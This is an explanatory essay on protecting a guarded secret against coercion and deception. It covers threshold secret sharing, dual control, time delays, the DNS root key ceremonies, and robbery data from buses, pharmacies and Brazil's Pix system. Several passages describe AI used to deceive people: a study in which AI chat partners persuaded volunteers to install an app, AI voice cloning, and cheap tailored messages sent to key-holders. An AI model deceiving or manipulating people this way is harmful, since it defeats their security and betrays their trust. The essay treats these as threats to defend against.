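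An AI can also take its time, as the axios attackers did. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues had volunteers exchange messages for a week with partners they took to be human, some of whom were AI models. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, a request similar to the one that led to Saayman losing his account. The AI partners persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%, though the exact difference is uncertain because the group was small.

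None of these experiments tested whether someone who expected an attack would reveal a guarded secret. A click gives an attacker much less than a passphrase does, and the volunteers had no vault to protect and no security training. Mara can also follow a simple rule of never telling anyone the passphrase, since nobody honest needs her to. An AI that asked for it outright would probably succeed far less often with her than these figures suggest. The rule would not protect her from a false update, because she would still be typing the passphrase only into her own computer.

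## What changes when a secret is split among several people

Mara's organisation could split the secret so that nobody, including Mara, can open the vault alone. A seeker would then have to trick, bribe or hurt several people instead of one, and Mara's death would no longer lock the vault for good. Banks and companies that look after large sums of digital money commonly work this way.

### How to split a secret

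In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a threshold scheme that splits a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. This is safer than splitting a six-word passphrase among three people by giving each of them two words, because a thief with one pair and a copy of the vault could guess the other four words in about 30 minutes.

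The simplest version uses a straight line. Many lines pass through one point, but only one passes through two. Suppose the secret is 42 and Mara wants any two of three colleagues to be able to recover it. She picks a random slope, say 71, and works out the height of the line at steps 1, 2 and 3:

height = 42 + 71 × step.

She does the sums on a clock with 97 hours, so that 0 follows 96. The heights 113, 184 and 255 become 16, 87 and 61 on the clock, and she gives each colleague one of the three results.

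The first two colleagues can subtract 16 from 87 to find the slope, 71. Going back one step from 16 gives −55, which is 42 on the clock. The first colleague alone knows only that the line passes through 16 at step 1. Every secret from 0 to 96 fits exactly one such line, and all the slopes are equally likely, so knowing the number 16 doesn't make any secret more or less likely than before.

If recovering the secret should require three people, Mara uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. For a real passphrase, she turns the words into a number and uses a clock with more hours than there are possible passphrases. The number of hours must be prime for the method to work.

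Splitting the passphrase doesn't protect Mara if she still remembers it. Her organisation would have to replace it with a random one that a machine creates and splits without showing it to anybody. Whoever puts the pieces back together also briefly has the whole secret. Many digital wallets avoid this by never joining the pieces. Their "multi-signature" rules require separate signatures from, say, three of five people to make a payment.

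### Other ways to stop one person acting alone

Dual control requires two people to act together, for instance because a box has two locks and each person holds one key. This makes an attack harder, but attackers can target both people, as the Northern Bank gang did when it went to the homes of two officials on the same night.

A delay works like the time lock in Schelling's example. Swambo (2022), in *Evolving Bitcoin Custody*, designed a bitcoin vault that delays every withdrawal so that the owner or an automatic server can reject it. A robber who forces the owner to start a withdrawal has to keep control of the owner until the delay ends, and the server may still reject the withdrawal.

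A duress signal lets a victim appear to cooperate. In *Negação plausível em sequestros relâmpagos*, D'Oliveira and Fernandes (2024) designed a "panic mode" for Brazilian banking apps. A second password opens what looks like the normal app but shows altered balances. They argue that a restriction the robber can see may provoke violence. The Brazilian bank Nubank introduced a "street mode" in late 2022 that limits payments when the phone is away from a chosen Wi-Fi network, and a robber who notices it may try to beat the victim into lifting it.

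An organisation can also hide who its holders are. In the earlier example, a seeker who knew only that one of ten employees had the passphrase was better off leaving them all alone.

### The key at the root of the internet

The best-documented example of a shared secret protects the domain name system, which converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures let a computer detect forged answers. Each signature depends on one higher up, and the chain ends at a single private key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, calls this root key the system's global trust anchor in its *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026).

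ICANN keeps the root key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Seven volunteers called crypto officers serve each site, according to a presentation by Ondřej Filip to Czech and Slovak network operators. At least three take part in each key ceremony. ICANN holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between the two sites, and films them all. Another seven volunteers hold shares of a recovery key, and any five could help restore the root key from a backup if the equipment at both sites failed.

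None of these people knows the root key. It is stored in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone interferes with them, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains. Activating a device takes three of seven smart cards, which are kept in deposit boxes inside a safe. Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony* adds that each box has two locks. A crypto officer has one key, the ceremony's administrator has the other, and different staff open the safes. Someone who kidnapped an officer would get only a metal key to one of the two locks on a box in a guarded building.

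The schedule also leaves time to deal with problems. IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the DNS root, reports in *Key Signing Ceremonies* that the ceremony on 16 July 2025 prepared keys for use from October. If an officer fell ill or disappeared, the staff could call another or wait. They replaced one officer in October 2024 and two more in February 2025.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the names, countries and roles of ICANN's key-holders. One of them, writing for APNIC, says that outside witnesses help the public trust the system. Publishing the names would be reckless if each person could use the key alone, but none of them can, so an attacker can do little with any one name.

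This case is weak evidence of how well splitting a secret protects people, because few criminals would want the root key even if one person held it. A thief could not sell it as easily as bitcoin, and other people would probably notice forged signatures. Better evidence comes from ordinary robberies, where the reward is cash or drugs and police count the attacks.

### What happened when bus drivers stopped carrying change

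Robberies and assaults of American bus drivers increased fivefold between 1963 and 1968, according to *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers*. Drivers carried cash to give change. In May 1968, robbers shot a driver in Washington, D.C., and another driver was murdered eight days later. The city's buses then switched to exact fares, and drivers gave scrip (paper credit) instead of change. *Crime on the Bus* reports only two robberies between 11 June and 31 August.

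Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974) report in *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime* that bus robberies in New York rose from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month by the time exact fares began in August 1969. Afterwards, there were never more than seven a month. They also cite a Stanford Research Institute study of 15 cities that made the same change, where monthly robberies fell by 98% on average. The study compared short periods, one to six months before the change and four to nine months after, but a fall that large in so many cities is unlikely to be chance.

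Some of the robbers moved to the subway. Robberies there had been rising by 46% a year, and after the change they rose by 92% a year. A transit patrolman told the New York Times that the people who used to rob buses and taxis were now robbing change booths.

Chaiken and colleagues think this overstates the harm. Subway robberies had grown by about 56% a year since 1965, but fell below that trend while bus robberies were common. After exact fares arrived, they returned to the trend and did not go far above it. The total for buses and subways had also been above the trend while bus robberies were common, so exact fares apparently prevented some robberies as well as moving others to the subway. Even so, subway clerks and passengers lost the brief relief they had while robbers targeted bus drivers. According to an economic argument that the study cites, someone in charge of buses, taxis and subways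 together might not have chosen exact fares.

Exact fares did not stop people from attacking drivers for other reasons. Oakland's bus company recorded 25 physical assaults on drivers in the first four months of 1974, years after most robberies had ended.

### Time-delay safes in pharmacies

Unlike a bus driver who carries no change, a pharmacist with a time-delay safe can still hand something over after a few minutes. In 2015, British Columbia began requiring pharmacies to keep narcotics in safes that open at least five minutes after someone enters the combination. Pharmacy robberies fell from 36 in 2013/14 to two in 2016/17, according to the Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police (OACP). Alberta introduced a similar rule in July 2022. By January 2023, Edmonton reported no pharmacy robberies and Calgary reported an 80% fall.

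The safes probably explain only part of the drop in robberies in British Columbia. The same rules required cameras and warning signs, and robberies in Vancouver had already started to fall in 2014. Illegal fentanyl was also spreading around then, which may have given some robbers another source of drugs. The American pharmacy chain CVS reports a smaller effect, with 50% fewer robberies in areas where it had installed the safes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CVS adds time-delay safes to all 446 Massachusetts pharmacies to prevent robberies*. None of these figures measures how many robbers turned to other victims.

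Jakleen Abdelmalak, a pharmacist near Toronto whose shop was robbed twice in three days, thinks the delay can be dangerous. She told the local news site INsauga, in *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won't stop everyone*, that some robbers are already very anxious when they come in, and a wait of five or ten minutes may not make them give up. The staff then have to spend that time with them. A delay can therefore reduce the number of robberies but make some of the remaining ones worse.

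### Brazil's night-time limit

Brazil tried a limit on a much larger scale. In November 2020, its central bank launched Pix, which moves money between accounts in seconds. "Lightning kidnappings", in which criminals hold someone briefly and empty their accounts, rose by 40% in São Paulo in the first half of 2021, and a police officer quoted in Finextra's *Brazilian kidnappers take advantage of new PIX payments system* blamed Pix.

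In August 2021, the central bank announced a limit of R$1,000 (about $200) on transfers between individuals from 8pm to 6am. Wellton Máximo of the state news agency reported that customers who wanted a higher limit would have to wait 24 to 48 hours. People could also register trusted accounts for larger payments, but only with 24 hours' notice, according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Banco Central divulga limite de movimentação no Pix*. A captor who forced someone to change these settings would have to hold the victim for at least a day to benefit.

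São Paulo state recorded 165 kidnappings from January to September 2022, more than the 160 in all of 2021, according to The Rio Times' *Kidnappings in São Paulo state reach the highest level in 15 years*. D'Oliveira and Fernandes found a similar rise in official figures for the city, where cases doubled in 2021 and reached three times the 2020 level in 2022. The number then fell but stayed well above the 2020 level.

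These numbers can't show whether there would have been more kidnappings without the limit. They are also unreliable. João Henrique Martins, a state security official, told a committee of the state legislature in 2023 that police may record the same kind of attack as robbery, extortion or kidnapping for ransom. Alesp's *Comissão Parlamentar de Inquérito Golpes com Pix e Clonagem de Cartões* (2023) reports that the two police forces and the banks each had a different count.

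The limit might have done less than exact fares for several reasons. The victim could still pay something at once, and a captor could wait for the morning, when the limit rose. Captors could also take money through withdrawals and loans. *A Taxonomy of Pix Fraud in Brazil* (2025) cites a BBC report from July 2022 about a man whose captors held him in woodland for eight hours and took R$160,000 this way. Captors could also demand money from someone whose account they did not control. In March 2023, a gang lured an estate agent to a false date near São Paulo and demanded between R$20,000 and R$30,000 from his wife, according to ABCD Jornal's *Foram cumpridos 26 mandados de busca e apreensão* (2023).

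A robber on a bus or in a pharmacy has to leave before the police come, so even a short wait raises his risk of being caught. A kidnapper who has taken the victim somewhere private can wait much longer. Splitting Mara's secret should therefore protect her best if she has nothing of value to give on her own, however long the seeker holds her.

### The chance that three of five give in

Suppose that Mara's organisation splits the passphrase among five people so that any three can rebuild it, and that a seeker attacks all five. If each gives in with probability *p*, and what happens to one has no effect on the others, the seeker gets the secret with probability

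10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five people give in. When *p* is 0.3, they add up to 0.16, so the secret is safer than with one holder. When *p* is 0.7, they add up to 0.84, and the secret is less safe because the seeker has extra chances to find people who give in. The two arrangements are equally safe when *p* is 0.5, so splitting a secret makes it safer only if each holder is more likely to resist than to give in.

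The split also makes the attack more expensive. In the earlier example, where the vault was worth 100 and each attack cost 10, attacking a lone holder was worth 60. Attacking all five people at once is worth

0.84 × 100 − 5 × 10 = 34,

which is less than the 40 the seeker could get by paying specialists to guess the passphrase. It would therefore leave the five alone, although force would probably succeed. If it could attack them one by one and stop as soon as the outcome was clear, it would need about 3.9 attacks on average and the plan would be worth about 45. But the first victim's disappearance might warn the others. And if the seeker had no way to guess the passphrase, even 34 would be worth having, and five people would get hurt instead of one.

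The result changes if each attempt costs the seeker 1 instead of 10, because attacking a lone holder is then worth 69 and attacking all five is worth 79. With *p* at 0.7, splitting the secret makes an attack more attractive whenever an attempt costs less than about 3.4. Violence rarely costs that little, but an AI could send five people carefully tailored messages for almost nothing.

Most tricks and bribes work much less than 70% of the time. If each holder has a 5% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least three of the five accept is about 0.1%. The axios attackers are known to have approached seven maintainers, but they needed to trick only one, because he could publish a new version alone. If one person in seven falls for a trick, the chance that at least three of five do is about 2%.

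### When one method works on everyone

These calculations assume that the holders fail independently. If they all use the same laptop, trust the same help desk and had the same training, a trick that works on one may work on all of them. In the extreme case, either everyone gives in or nobody does, so five holders are as safe as one.

A small shared weakness matters most when each holder is hard to fool. If one percentage point of each of the five people's 5% chance of failing comes from a flaw they all share, the chance of losing the secret rises from about 0.1% to about 1.1%. Adding more holders would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from that flaw.

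At Bybit, the shared weakness was the software that all the signers used. An AI system could be another if all five holders asked it whether a message was genuine.

Splitting a key among more people does not protect it if the cryptography is broken. Anyone who could calculate the root key from its public counterpart would not need the crypto officers, the cards or the buildings. In early 2026, ICANN proposed moving the root key to P-256, the method that Google and Mozilla announced they would leave in December. It is not public whether the discovery behind that month's warnings affects P-256.

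An organisation can make failures more independent by choosing holders who live in different countries, use different equipment and work for different employers. ICANN does some of this by recruiting its volunteers from around the world.

### What the holders can charge

As the only holder, Mara could veto any deal, and she could charge 30, half of the 60 that her help saved the seeker.

If recovering the passphrase takes all five holders, each has a veto. If the seeker and the five holders split the 60 equally, each gets 10, so the holders together get 50, more than Mara got alone. But one holder who insists on 40 can ruin the deal for everyone.

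When any three of five holders can reconstruct the secret, no single holder is essential. Suppose three holders agree to help for 10 each. The other two get nothing, so one of them offers to replace a member of the group for 9. The replaced holder then offers 8, and so on. If the holders lose nothing by helping, the price falls to zero. The groups in Mohseni's model undercut one another in the same way.

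In practice, the price might not fall all the way. Holders may not know what the others have offered, or may be ashamed to undercut a friend. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a gain according to what each person adds on average, gives each of the five holders 6 and the seeker 30. Three holders could also agree to refuse together, since the remaining two can't open the vault. But the agreement would hold only if its members could bind themselves to it. If the three expected to split 30 equally, the seeker could offer one of them 11 and the two outsiders 1 each, and pay only 13.

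The table compares the arrangements when the seeker attacks everyone. It also shows how likely the organisation is to lose the secret if each holder has a 10% chance of dying or forgetting before anyone makes a replacement.

| | One holder | Any 3 of 5 | All 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker succeeds if each holder gives in with probability 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Seeker succeeds if each holder gives in with probability 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 17% |
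| Price each holder can charge | 30 | 0 to 6 | 10 |
| Chance of losing the secret | 10% | 0.9% | 41% |

Requiring every holder to recover the secret makes the arrangement hardest to attack and gives each holder a veto, but it is also very likely to lock the organisation out of its own vault. Requiring any three of five holders is much safer against accidents, but it makes each holder replaceable, both to the organisation and to anyone seeking the secret.

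In a 3-of-5 split, a thief can lose any two holders and still get in, so he has less reason to keep Mara alive, but also less reason to target her. The fraudster who wants the vault to stay shut would have to kill three people instead of one. If all five holders were needed to open it, killing any one of them would be enough.

### Backups and recovery

An organisation that worries about losing the secret will want a backup, and every backup gives a seeker another place to look. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) compares 77 systems for recovering lost keys to digital money and similar assets. It shows that measures that help owners regain access also add people, records and decisions that an attacker can exploit. A friend who can help Mara reset her access is also someone a seeker can deceive or threaten. Only three of the 77 systems came with a study of how people used them,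 so it is unclear how well these systems work for someone who is frightened or grieving.

### Attackers who do not know or do not believe it

Splitting the secret protects Mara from attack only if the seeker knows it has been split. A robber who thinks she can open the vault alone will still attack her. If she explains that she needs two colleagues, he may assume she is lying, because a lone holder would have reason to say the same thing.

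The thresholds are the same as for a seeker who is unsure which employee holds the passphrase. If he has no other way in, he will attack unless he thinks there is less than about a 14% chance that she can open the vault alone. To deter him, she would have to make him almost sure before he arrived that she could not help him.

Pharmacies put up signs about their safes to deter robbers. An organisation could similarly publish its rule that three people must act together, let outsiders check it, and keep the holders' names private. But wrench attackers who pick victims from a leaked list of owners may never see such a notice.

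A seeker who believes the secret is split may still target Mara. He could make her phone two colleagues and ask for their shares, or have an AI make the calls in a copy of her voice. He could also hold her hostage until the others opened the vault, as the gang did when it turned to the estate agent's wife. Requiring the holders to meet in person, as the root key's officers do, prevents the phone deception, but the holders could still meet and let a hostage-taker in, as the two Northern Bank officials did.
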